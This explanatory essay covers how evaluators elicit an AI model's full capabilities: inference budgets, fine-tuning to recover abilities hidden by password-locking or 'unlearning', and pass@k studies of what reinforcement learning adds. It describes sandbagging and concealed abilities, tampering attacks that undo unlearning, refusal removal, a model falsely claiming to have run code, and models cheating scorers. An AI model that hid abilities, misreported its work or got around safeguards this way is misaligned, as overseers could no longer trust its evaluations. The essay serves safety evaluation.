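On some tasks, working carefully helps more than working longer. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested the same kind of agent on 39 public hacking challenges and on 31 questions about simulated break-ins, which it had to answer by searching a company's security logs. DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 76% of the hacking challenges within $0.80 per attempt and 86% within $2.10. On the break-in questions, doubling its limit from $2.10 to $4.20 led to about 500 more tool calls but raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%, a difference well within the range of chance. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 93.9% on those questions with roughly an eighth as many calls. Agents that had missed the crucial log entry mostly spent the extra money on more searches.

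Even there, the protocol may explain part of the flat result. The researchers also capped each investigation at 250 messages, and DeepSeek v4 Flash hit that limit in 14 of 93 runs at the larger budget. In a plainer example from the same study, DeepSeek v4 Pro appeared to gain nothing on the hacking challenges from spending above $0.80, but its runs could not spend more than $0.75.

HealthBench's flat curve also needs caution. Without feedback, every run ended because the model repeated itself, so none came near the 10M tokens available. A larger cap could not have changed that, but a scaffold that cleared the model's memory and restarted it might have. Before concluding that more tokens don't help, evaluators should check why the runs stopped, because if most ended on a message limit, a timeout or a rule against repetition, the token budget wasn't what limited the model.

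A larger inference budget can also make a model less accurate. In *Beyond Trajectory Rewards* (2026), two of three web-search agents trained with RL became less accurate when they were allowed a very large number of tool calls. The third, trained with the paper's own method, remained stable, so the decline may come more from how the agents were trained than from long searches.

Small budgets were easier to justify in older evaluations. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that most models at the time stopped improving far below their token limits. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that performance still plateaus for models from every release period, but the largest useful budget has grown over time.

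### Paying for it, and where to stop

A single long run is cheap, but repeated runs add up. At 50M tokens, AISI's hacking runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, while a few of Irregular's hardest runs approached $100. Jorgensen and colleagues describe a full evaluation of five runs on each of 107 tasks, with 50M tokens per run. At AISI's average price, those 535 runs would cost about $5,350 per model with one scaffold.

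Jorgensen and colleagues found that 20 runs stopped at 1M tokens were enough to tell successive generations of models apart. But they found it hard to predict which new tasks a new model would solve, and those tasks matter most for an upper-bound claim. Short runs are good for following a trend or deciding which models to test with a larger budget.

AISI suggests using cost per success, a measure proposed by Irregular, to help choose the budget. It is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It should fall at first as a larger budget lets more attempts succeed, then rise as failed runs continue for longer. Choosing the budget with the lowest cost per success can understate what a model can do, as the five attempts from the earlier example show. With a cap of 1M tokens, they use 4.4M in total and produce one success. With a cap of 20M, they use 55.4M and produce three,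 or about 18.5M per success. The smaller budget uses far fewer tokens per success, but it gives a 20% success rate for a model that can reach 60%. Cost per success is the right measure only for an attacker who can retry freely.

For an upper-bound claim, the inference budget should match what the reference actor could spend. The hypothetical attacker specified earlier could spend $1,000 on each attempt, more than 16 times the cost of AISI's most expensive run, so an evaluation capped at 50M tokens would leave most of that money unspent. The evaluator should raise the cap until the model stops solving new tasks or an attempt costs $1,000. Because $1,000 buys more tokens as prices fall, the evaluator may have to repeat the test with a larger cap even if the model and the attacker stay the same.

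## Eliciting capability by further training

Better prompts and scaffolds and larger budgets all leave a model's weights unchanged. If a model has learned to refuse certain requests, or to answer them badly, an evaluator can use millions of tokens and get only refusals and bad answers. She can instead fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further before testing it.

Some attackers could also fine-tune the model. Even when none could, fine-tuning may reveal abilities that an undiscovered prompt would also bring out. It doesn't replace work on scaffolds, because it doesn't show how much a model gains from better tools.

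### Demonstrations and scores

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. This can work even if the model has never given a good answer itself, but it needs good examples. Few people can write them for expert tasks, and nobody can for tasks beyond human ability.

RL requires a way to score the model's own attempts, and some of those attempts have to succeed. Suppose the evaluator collects 640 attempts in each round of training. If the model succeeds once in 100 attempts, a round will almost certainly include a success. The chance falls to 47% if it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, and to 0.6% if it succeeds once in 100,000. If a model held back on every attempt, RL would have no successes to reward.

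### Password-locked models

To find out how well fine-tuning recovers hidden abilities, researchers need models that they know have some. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, made such models by training a strong model on two kinds of examples:

training set = {(x, weak answer)} ∪ {(password + x + password, strong answer)}

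The model learns to give a strong model's answers when the prompt contains a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. In the coding experiment, for example, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model imitated the poor programs of a 1-billion-parameter model when the password was missing. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden ability without using the password. They used the model's score with the password to measure how much there was to recover.

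Training repeatedly on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the ability on tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information and is easy to memorise.

Poor demonstrations worked less well. After training on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked model did better than Llama 7B but often scored far below its own level with the password, however many examples it saw. Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude before testing it for dangerous capabilities, and Greenblatt and colleagues consider that test weaker evidence as a result. Even good demonstrations failed to recover full performance on a fourth task, explaining mistakes in code, probably because the model couldn't imitate them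 well.

Demonstrations in one subject could also recover ability in another. When the researchers locked one model on both coding and mathematics, demonstrations from either subject improved its performance on both. This happened even when each subject had its own password, although those locks were weaker to begin with. Demonstrations from a subject that the researchers had never locked had little effect.

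To train the model without demonstrations, the researchers had it write 640 answers, trained it on the best 64, and repeated the process. This recovered most of the model's ability in coding and code criticism. It did worse on mathematics, where the locked model was imitating a model so weak that it rarely produced a correct answer. When the locked model produced random text, reinforcement learning recovered nothing.

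Real hidden abilities may be harder to elicit. The researchers had trained the strong model for each task, which may have made the ability unusually easy to bring out. They also added the locks late, by fine-tuning, and later training can often undo such changes easily. To test whether this timing mattered, they trained very small models with the lock in place from the start. These models could still be unlocked, but needed two to four times as many demonstrations.

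In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) built a model whose hidden abilities were harder to elicit, using circuit-breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing on chosen inputs. Prompting recovered its ability to answer multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning recovered its ability to write code. An evaluator who compared the methods only on multiple-choice questions would have concluded that prompting was enough. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning wherever possible, but it may not always work. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) built a model that partly resists it.

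### Knowledge that developers tried to remove

Developers sometimes try to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, which researchers call unlearning. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether the knowledge is gone. They applied eight unlearning methods to hazardous biology knowledge in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They saved versions at different stages and added one that other researchers had published, for a total of 65 models. They then attacked each model in 11 ways, five that changed only the prompt and six that tampered with the model's internal activity or weights.

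The table gives scores on a multiple-choice biology test for the original model and for the best version from four of the eight methods.

| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random Misdirection for Unlearning | 26% | 34% | 57% |
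| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

After Representation Rerouting, fine-tuning brought back most of the knowledge, though an evaluator who used only prompts would have concluded that nearly all of it was gone. For every method that left the model otherwise usable, 16 training steps or fewer were enough to recover over 30 percentage points. For six of the eight methods, a single step recovered over 25. Tamper Attack Resistance held up better, but models trained with it had difficulty writing fluent text.

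The result also matters for closed models, whose users can't change the weights. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack. AISI then tried prompt attacks it had kept secret from the other researchers, and fine-tuning matched or beat these on 60 models. Fine-tuning therefore gives a cautious estimate of what undiscovered prompts might achieve, though the exceptions show it isn't a guaranteed upper bound. All 65 models came from the same small Llama model, so larger models may behave differently.

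Fine-tuning can also damage a model, and a damaged model's low score is a poor guide to what a more careful attacker could get. *TamperBench* (2026), a shared toolkit for tests of this kind, therefore measures a model's general ability after tampering as well as whether it answers harmful requests.

### Did the training reveal the skill or teach it?

If a model fails a test but passes after fine-tuning, the fine-tuning may have taught it the skill. This isn't a concern with password-locked models, because the researchers know the ability was there, but it is a concern with unlearning. Che and colleagues fine-tuned their models on biology papers, so some of the "recovered" knowledge could have been new. However, one training step on 64 examples is very unlikely to teach enough biology to raise a score by 25 points.

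The difference between teaching a model a skill and eliciting one it already has matters for some claims but not others. If an attacker has the weights and can afford the training, a skill he can teach the model is as dangerous as one it already has. If he can only write prompts, counting a newly taught skill would overstate the risk. An evaluator who suspects the model of deliberately underperforming also needs to know whether it had the skill before she trained it.

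Accuracy can't settle the question. As Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out, a hidden ability and a missing one can look identical before training, and scores can rise with more data in both cases. They propose measuring how much information the model absorbs from the training examples. If a model gives the correct answer a probability q, that answer costs −log₂ q bits, which is 2 bits for a blind guess among four options. The excess description length is

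EDL = Σ (ℓᵢ − L)

where ℓᵢ is the cost of the i-th training answer just before the model trains on it, and L is the fully trained model's average cost on new questions.

Two models could start by guessing and both reach an average loss of 0.2 bits after training on 100 questions. If the first model's loss is 2 bits on the first answer and 0.2 bits on each one after that, its EDL is 1.8 bits. If the second improves steadily, its EDL is about 90 bits. The second absorbed about 50 times as much information to reach the same loss. The first probably already had the ability and only needed to learn what the questions required.

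*Bits That Count* reports the same pattern in real language models. Revealing an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, and sometimes a single example was enough. Controlled experiments linked the difference to whether the model had relevant knowledge beforehand. But a model that is only learning the answer format also improves quickly at first, so an evaluator should look at how far the score rises as well as how fast.

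Another test restricts how many of the model's parameters can change. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, found that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could close up to half the performance gap between a pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands or tens of thousands of parameters. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold 200 bytes, about two lines of text, which is enough to point the model towards something it knows but leaves very little room to store a new skill.

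Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, applied the idea to behaviour. They trained a model on examples of a behaviour while allowing only a fraction p of the trainable parameters to change, and compared the result with unrestricted training:

recovered share = score with fraction p ÷ score with all trainable parameters

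An extensive prompt search had already found that one open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, sometimes falsely claims to have run code, but had found no prompt that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the parameters free to change, the recovered share was 0.64 for the false claims about code and zero for the other two behaviours.

The method works only within a certain range of parameters. With too few the model learns nothing, and with too many it learns any behaviour. In experiments with five models that the researchers had given hidden behaviours, the best range was 3% to 10% for most behaviours but 10% to 50% for one. An evaluator therefore can't reuse a cut-off from another experiment and needs a comparison, either a similar model without the behaviour or another behaviour that the model is believed to lack. Kane and colleagues don't report how often the method gives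 false positives or false negatives. Their evidence about hidden abilities is also indirect, because the models they studied could already produce the behaviours and differed only in how readily they did so.

The most convincing test of whether a model already had a skill is to train it on something that could not have taught it that skill. If demonstrations in mathematics restore a model's coding, the coding ability must have been there already. Similarly, models that Finke and colleagues had trained to conceal software flaws began to report them after fine-tuning on unrelated chat answers, though this no longer happened once the researchers hardened the models against further training. Weak demonstrations provide a similar test. If a locked model outperforms Llama 7B after training on Llama 7B's answers, it can't have copied the extra ability from them.

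A negative result from training on unrelated data is much weaker evidence than a positive one, because such training often leaves a hidden ability hidden. An evaluator could start with unrelated data and, if nothing appears, try a few relevant demonstrations, training a comparison model in the same way. If the skill appears only after extensive training, she can't tell whether the training revealed it or taught it. She should report how much training it took, because in either case that is what matters for an attacker with the weights.

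### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. According to its safety documentation, OpenAI's own tests found that the larger model fell short of the company's "High" capability level in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. In biology, High means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Those tests covered the model as released, so Wallace and colleagues examined whether fine-tuning could raise it to High in biology or cybersecurity.

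The researchers first used RL to reduce the model's refusals to nearly zero, without harming its general ability. They then trained one version for biology, with access to a web browser, and another for hacking competitions. They compared these with OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below the High capability level, and three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

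The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. In cybersecurity, training raised the score on professional-level competition problems by less than the margin of error. None of the models, including o3, could complete any of the five simulated network attacks without hints.

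The researchers attribute most of the improvement in biology to the browser and to the model no longer refusing requests, so the training mainly made existing knowledge and tools usable. Cybersecurity hardly improved because the original model never refused the hacking tasks, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Its usual mistakes were general, such as misjudging time limits and giving up too early. Three techniques, including imitating a stronger model's successful attempts, each added at most four points.

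OpenAI decided to release gpt-oss partly because its researchers concluded that the model added little to the biological capabilities of open models. They can be criticized for fine-tuning gpt-oss but not other open-weight models, and so underestimating what attackers could do with those. But this makes the claim that gpt-oss added little safer, because fine-tuning the other models too would have made gpt-oss look like a smaller advance.

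The absolute claim is harder to defend because it requires both that the fine-tuned model is weaker than o3 and that o3 is below High. METR (2025), which reviewed the study for OpenAI, notes that o3 already exceeded the expert baselines on three of four biology evaluations. The exception was ProtocolQA, which tests finding mistakes in protocols, so the case for rating o3 below High depended heavily on that one benchmark. METR asked for clear criteria for a High rating. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but it did not share them or explain the reasoning behind them, so outsiders can't check whether o3 was below High.

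In its review, METR could suggest only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and it worked under a non-disclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over what it published. It made 17 recommendations and rated six as urgent. By METR's count, OpenAI fully implemented five of the six. One of these led the researchers to train the model on protocols with deliberate errors, which made ProtocolQA a stronger test. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company declined a suggestion from its outside reviewers to generate several answers and pick the best on every evaluation, because it expected little further gain.

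The test also did not cover every kind of training. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology texts out of the pre-training data, and nobody tested adding them back, as an attacker could. RL is good at improving how a model uses its knowledge, but it may not supply facts that the model never learned. Wallace and colleagues were somewhat reassured by a comparison with OpenAI's o4-mini, which was pre-trained on about twice as much biology data but did no better on the biology tests. That suggests an attacker would gain little by adding the texts back.

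### When developers fine-tune for evaluations

Greenblatt and colleagues cite policies from 2023 and 2024 in which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind said they would use fine-tuning in their evaluations. But a former OpenAI employee reviewed the companies' public reports in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* and found that only OpenAI had committed to testing versions trained for specific dangerous tasks. It was unclear from the reports whether OpenAI was doing so. A commenter who had worked on the first dangerous-capability tests in 2022 recalled that everyone then expected fine-tuning to become routine, and was disappointed that it had not almost three years later.

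These accounts rest on what companies had published, and a company may test more than it reports. The gpt-oss study shows that OpenAI ran such a test at least once, for a release that obviously needed it. Testing a reduced-refusal version is not enough if someone steals the weights, if the company sells fine-tuning without strong checks, or if the model is hiding an ability. Otherwise, developers of closed models can argue that it is enough, because their users can't train the model on dangerous tasks. Outside evaluators rarely have the access or the time to do the further training themselves.

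Readers of a system card that mentions a "helpful-only" model need to know how that model was trained, because a model trained only to stop refusing may still perform far below its limit on a dangerous task, especially one that requires skills ordinary training never rewarded.

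## Separating what reinforcement learning added from what was already there

An evaluator who fine-tunes a model has to ask whether the training taught the model a skill or revealed one it already had. The same question applies to a developer's own RL. Suppose a model repairs 10% of a set of broken programs before RL and 45% after. It may have learned to repair programs it could never repair before, or it may now reliably repair programs it used to repair only occasionally.

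If RL only makes existing abilities more reliable, an attacker who can easily retry may get almost as much from the model before RL as after it. An evaluator could also predict how much RL will improve a model by giving it many attempts at each task beforehand. Neither is true if RL creates new abilities.

### Why the ordinary success rate can't tell

The ordinary success rate is pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Researchers compare it with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. To estimate pass@k for a problem, the evaluator makes n attempts, where n is at least k, and counts the successes, c:

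pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. With ten attempts and two successes, 56 of the 252 possible sets of five contain no success, so pass@5 is 78%. Putting the observed success rate of 20% into 1 − (1 − 0.2)⁵ gives 67%, and this shortcut underestimates pass@k on average. A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems.

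A base model, meaning the checkpoint before RL, might solve each of two problems 10% of the time. After RL, the model might solve one of them 90% of the time and never solve the other.

| Attempts (k) | Base model | RL model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 45% |
| 6 | 47% | 50% |
| 7 | 52% | 50% |
| 50 | 99% | 50% |

Pass@1 more than quadruples even though the RL model no longer solves one of the two problems. A model that solved each problem 45% of the time would have the same pass@1 as the RL model, but its pass@7 would be 98%.

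Failures at large k still don't prove that a model can't solve a problem. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 53% chance of failing 64 times in a row. Given enough attempts, even a model producing random text would write a correct solution. A claim that RL created an ability therefore needs to specify k, which should be a number of attempts that somebody might really make.

### Where the curves cross

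In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RL with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer. For mathematics, they tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion on six problem sets. They allowed up to 128 or 1,024 attempts (k) per problem, depending on the set. They also tested two coding models and one that solves problems containing images.

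With one attempt per problem (k = 1), the RL models solved more problems than the base models, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems, the 7-billion-parameter RL model solved 19, and the base model solved all of those and four more. In a sample of about 50 coding problems, the RL model solved one that the base model missed, but missed four that the base model solved.

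Yue and colleagues concluded from this that RL makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and narrows the range of problems it can solve. Their comparison with distillation, where a model learns from a stronger model's written reasoning, supports the first conclusion. Distillation raised the curve at every k, so the base model's curve wasn't a limit on what a model of that size could learn.

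It is less certain that RL narrows the range of problems a model can solve. After one 7-billion-parameter model was trained with each of six RL algorithms, its pass@256 on held-out problems was between 67.0% and 69.7%, compared with 69.1% for the base model. Three of the six versions finished slightly above the base model. In those runs, the trained models' pass@k curves mostly met the base model's curve rather than crossing it, and the clearest losses came with longer training.

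### Lucky guesses

A model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning, and more attempts give it more chances to do so. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that correct answers reached by bad reasoning account for the base models' apparent recovery. Their metric, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the written reasoning, or "chain of thought" (CoT), are correct.

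One study compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by RL, using up to 1,024 attempts per problem. An 8-billion-parameter model checked each solution several times. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up, as before. When the reasoning also had to be right, the RL model stayed ahead at every k on the 2024 and 2025 AIME. The 2025 result is better evidence because that competition took place after the base model's training data ended. But the advantage was small on two easier benchmarks, and there was none on Minerva.

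Yue and colleagues had already checked for guessing by reading solutions by hand. Among the hardest AIME problems that the 7-billion-parameter base model got right, they could judge six, and five of those had at least one valid solution. For the RL model, it was four out of six. The samples are small, but they suggest that guessing explains only part of the base model's success. Guessing also can't explain the crossings in coding, where a program has to pass a set of tests. Wen and colleagues' automated checker covered far more solutions than anyone could read, but it makes mistakes, and over 1,024 attempts a few wrongly approved solutions can change the result for a problem.

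Wen and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that RL favours good reasoning even though it rewards only answers. GRPO, the algorithm behind most of these results, samples a group of answers to each question and gives each one an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. Let p be the share of attempts with correct reasoning, α the chance that correct reasoning leads to a correct answer, and β the same chance for faulty reasoning. For a large group with standard deviation σ, the average advantages are

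correct reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β) ÷ σ

faulty reasoning: −p(α − β) ÷ σ

If p is 20%, α is 90% and β is 10%, correct reasoning gets an average advantage of about +1.5 and faulty reasoning about −0.4, so correct reasoning becomes more common. The argument fails on questions where a shortcut reaches the answer more reliably than proper reasoning, because α is then below β. It also does less to settle the dispute than it may seem to, because if p is zero, there is no correct reasoning to reinforce. The argument therefore describes how RL makes existing good reasoning more frequent, which is what Yue and colleagues claim happens.

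### Longer training and combined skills

Another reply is that the RL runs were too short and too narrow. *ProRL* (2025) trained for much longer and reported that this expanded what models could solve. According to Wen and colleagues, the ProRL researchers suspected that earlier experiments had stayed within one subject, such as mathematics, and stopped before the model had explored enough. They found new patterns of reasoning after RL, but also acknowledged some loss in pass@k. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar case for curricula, which control the order of the training problems.

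In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue that RL teaches new skills by combining old ones, so that a model that can already carry out two operations separately learns to feed the result of one into the other. Whether the combination counts as a new ability is partly a matter of definition, but the practical difference can be large. Suppose a task has ten steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It completes the whole task about once in 1,000 attempts. Its pass@64 is 6%, so anyone limited to 64 attempts would probably see it fail every time, even though it can do every step. If RL raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the model completes the task 35% of the time.

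### Agents that act over many turns

The ten-step example resembles agentic work, in which each turn is one action and its result. Zhai, Shao and colleagues vary the number of turns as well as the number of attempts in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026). Their pass@(k,T) is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each is limited to T turns. More attempts can't always replace more turns. To give the nationality of a film's director, a model without that knowledge has to identify the director before looking up the nationality, so one search isn't enough.

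A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was trained with reinforcement learning (RL) on 200 questions, with a search tool covering ten paragraphs per question. On 100 new questions that required one search to build on another, the RL model did slightly worse than the original on a single attempt, at 33.5% against 36.3%. It moved ahead at around four attempts and led by 81% to 77% at 64 attempts. In mathematics the pattern is reversed, with the RL model ahead at first and the original overtaking it as attempts increase.

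The 4-point gap is small. The model gained five questions after RL and lost one. If each of those six had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur 22% of the time. On another 100 questions, where the two searches were independent, the split was again five to one. For both sets combined, the probability falls to 4%. RL usually improves pass@1 but didn't here, so this training may not be typical.

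The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is more informative. Zhai and colleagues trained another copy of the model on expert demonstrations for the same 200 questions. On the questions with dependent searches, the RL model solved nine that this copy couldn't, and the copy solved only one that the RL model couldn't. Training on demonstrations also narrowed the range of searches the model tried. In 64 attempts at a question, the copy tried about 15 different sequences of searches on average, compared with 40 for the original model and 46 for the RL model.

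Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* They trained models, mostly with 4 or 8 billion parameters, on tasks such as writing programs, querying databases and using a command line. The RL models stayed ahead of the base models as k rose to 128, and two other RL algorithms gave the same pattern. But the lead depended on how many turns the models could take. The table gives pass@8 for the 8-billion-parameter model with a quarter of the turns and with all of them.

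| Task (full number of turns) | Base, quarter | RL, quarter | Base, full | RL, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing a grid with hazards (70) | 34.0% | 31.9% | 58.5% | 78.0% |
| Writing programs (10) | 42.8% | 31.5% | 56.8% | 66.5% |
| Calling software tools (24) | 4.8% | 3.8% | 37.8% | 45.0% |
| Querying databases (10) | 29.8% | 27.0% | 40.8% | 49.4% |

An evaluator who allowed only a quarter of the turns would conclude that RL had made the model worse at everything. This seems to be because RL taught the models to recover from mistakes, which takes extra turns. When Zhu and colleagues put the 4-billion-parameter base and RL models in identical situations, the RL model chose the better next program or move less than half the time. When they deliberately inserted an error first, it chose better about two-thirds of the time. After these errors, the RL model finished the programming task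 in 38.5% of cases, against 22.9% for the base model.

This weakness at small budgets is avoidable. When Zhu and colleagues varied the turn limit at random during training, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 45.5% on programming with a quarter of the turns and 66.8% with all of them.

Their analysis of probabilities also helps explain how both sides of the dispute can be right. On command-line tasks, the probabilities the base model gave to the RL model's individual actions overlapped heavily with those it gave to its own. But whole successful trajectories were vastly more probable under the RL model. Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL expands what agents can do, but they likewise describe it as shifting a model towards strategies it already had.

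For single answers in mathematics and code, the evidence favours the view that ordinary RL mostly makes models more reliable at finding solutions they could already reach. For tasks that take many turns, RL can train a model to solve problems that the base model doesn't solve in 64 or 128 attempts, so the base model's pass@k isn't a reliable upper limit on what RL will achieve. This evidence doesn't settle the question for frontier models, because the mathematics results go up to 32 billion parameters and most of the agentic ones stop at 8 billion. Outsiders can't normally repeat the comparison on a closed model, because developers rarely release the checkpoint from before RL.

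### Gains that RL gets too much credit for

A base model may know an answer but fail to present it in the form the scorer expects. Yue and colleagues gave the base and RL-trained models the same prompt with no solved examples, and the base models often produced badly formatted or nonsensical text. RL corrects this quickly, so part of an early jump in pass@1 may come from learning the answer format. Evaluators can control for this by adding a few solved examples to the base model's prompt, accepting answers in any clear format, or briefly fine-tuning the base model on the format using questions from another subject. Yue and colleagues left out solved examples because these can also improve reasoning, so it is best to report the base model's score both with and without them.

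Leaked test questions can make RL appear to add less or more than it did. If a solution was in the base model's pre-training data and the model reproduces it once in 200 attempts, its pass@256 will be high, and RL will appear to have added nothing. If RL then makes the recall reliable, pass@1 rises with no improvement in reasoning. Wen and colleagues couldn't tell whether their base model did well on two older benchmarks because the problems were easy or because it had been trained on them. Evaluators can control for this by using problems published after the model's training data ended, or by changing the numbers in old ones so that a memorized answer is wrong.

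In 2025, researchers found that RL raised some models' math scores even when the rewards were random. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so they can't have taught the models any mathematics. The training probably strengthened a useful habit the models already had. Evaluators can control for this by training a second copy of the model with random rewards for the same number of steps, and crediting the real reward only with the improvement beyond that. They should repeat the comparison on a different family of models, since the effect appeared in some families and not others.

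### Testing checkpoints during training

Comparing only the first and last checkpoints can miss a peak in between. Yue and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model at three points during a training run, using the 2,000 problems it trained on, 821 held-out problems from the same collection, and MATH500, a separate and easier benchmark. Each cell gives pass@1, then pass@256.

| Checkpoint | Training problems | Held-out problems | MATH500 |
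|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.9% / 67.2% | 10.2% / 69.1% | 34.5% / 96.2% |
| Step 150 | 26.1% / 66.3% | 25.1% / 68.3% | 74.4% / 97.2% |
| Step 300 | 33.6% / 65.3% | 27.1% / 66.6% | 75.4% / 96.0% |
| Step 450 | 42.5% / 64.3% | 28.3% / 63.9% | 76.3% / 95.4% |

Up to step 150, the model improved about as much on held-out problems as on the ones it trained on. After that, pass@1 rose by another 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the held-out ones, as we would expect if the model were memorizing particular problems. On MATH500, pass@1 more than doubled while pass@256 hardly moved, so nearly all of that gain came from more reliably solving problems the model could already solve.

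The best checkpoint to test depends on the claim. The final checkpoint is best for a user who wants a correct answer the first time, but the base model was slightly better on the held-out problems for an attacker who can make 256 attempts and recognise a success. If a developer releases the weights of both the base and RL models, an evaluator making an upper-bound claim should test both.

Held-out problems from the same source show only whether the model has learned more than the training problems. Problems from other fields and in other formats show how far the improvement extends. Wen and colleagues suspect that their RL model gained nothing on Minerva because it had trained on mathematics with whole-number answers, while Minerva includes a lot of physics and free-form answers. Zhai and colleagues' search training had no overall effect on mathematics without tools. The models with and without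 this training each solved 84 of 100 problems, with three gained and three lost. Such a control also gives a rough idea of how many problems are gained or lost by chance.

The checkpoints need the same prompt, tools, turn limit and token limit, and the evaluator should tell either all of them the limits or none. Even then, the same number of attempts may use different numbers of tokens. If the RL model writes 8,000 tokens per attempt and the base model writes 1,000, the base model could make eight attempts with the tokens the RL model uses for one. Plotting performance against cumulative tokens allows a comparison at equal token use.

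Large values of k are expensive. At 256 attempts each, the 821 held-out problems take about 210,000 attempts per checkpoint. An evaluator with less money could run perhaps 16 attempts on every problem, then retest both checkpoints, with more attempts, on the problems that only one of them solved. She should discard the earlier attempts on those problems, because one checkpoint will have failed some of them by chance. If the base model still never solves a problem that the RL model often solves, that is good evidence of a gain that more attempts with the base model wouldn't have matched.

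She also needs to read some of the successful attempts. When Wen and colleagues repeated an RL run, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time after 180 steps, but a substantial share of its solutions still contained faulty reasoning. Reading can also reveal whether the model has learned to cheat the scorer.

### How much ability RL leaves unused

RL at the scale developers now use may already have brought out most of the ability that is easy to elicit, at least on the kinds of tasks they train on and at similar inference budgets. If so, evaluators of a new coding model have less to gain from clever prompts and scaffolds than they did a few years ago. This view is consistent with METR's finding that Claude Code and Codex did no better than its own general scaffolds, and with the gpt-oss study, where further training on hacking competitions improved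 performance by less than the margin of error.

Other results suggest that RL leaves much of a model's capability unelicited. Yue and colleagues tried six RL algorithms, and with each one the trained model's pass@1 on held-out problems was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. Some of that gap comes from lucky guesses, and developers' RL runs are far larger than these experiments, so they may leave less unelicited. But GPT-5.6 Sol came from such a developer, and changing two settings for handling its memory still nearly tripled its score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games.

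The argument is weakest for work that is hard to check. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) points out that RL with verifiable rewards works only where something can check the answer, as in mathematics or competitive programming. A model that programs very well but runs a small shop badly may therefore lack training in running shops, and better elicitation could improve it a lot.

An evaluator can make a cautious estimate by assuming that, with better elicitation, the model would do as well on messy tasks as it already does on the checkable tasks it trained on. If it completes half of the software tasks that take a person 12 hours, she assumes it could also complete half of the 12-hour tasks involved in, say, organising a fraud. This estimate will usually be too high, because messy tasks are harder to practise and to check. It could still be too low if the task depends on something the model does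 better than programming, such as persuading people.

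## Red-teaming: searching for what fixed tests do not find

Better prompts, larger budgets and further training all raise a model's score on existing tasks. Red-teaming is a search for harmful abilities and behaviour that those tasks don't cover. People or programs attack the model and use each result to choose the next attack.

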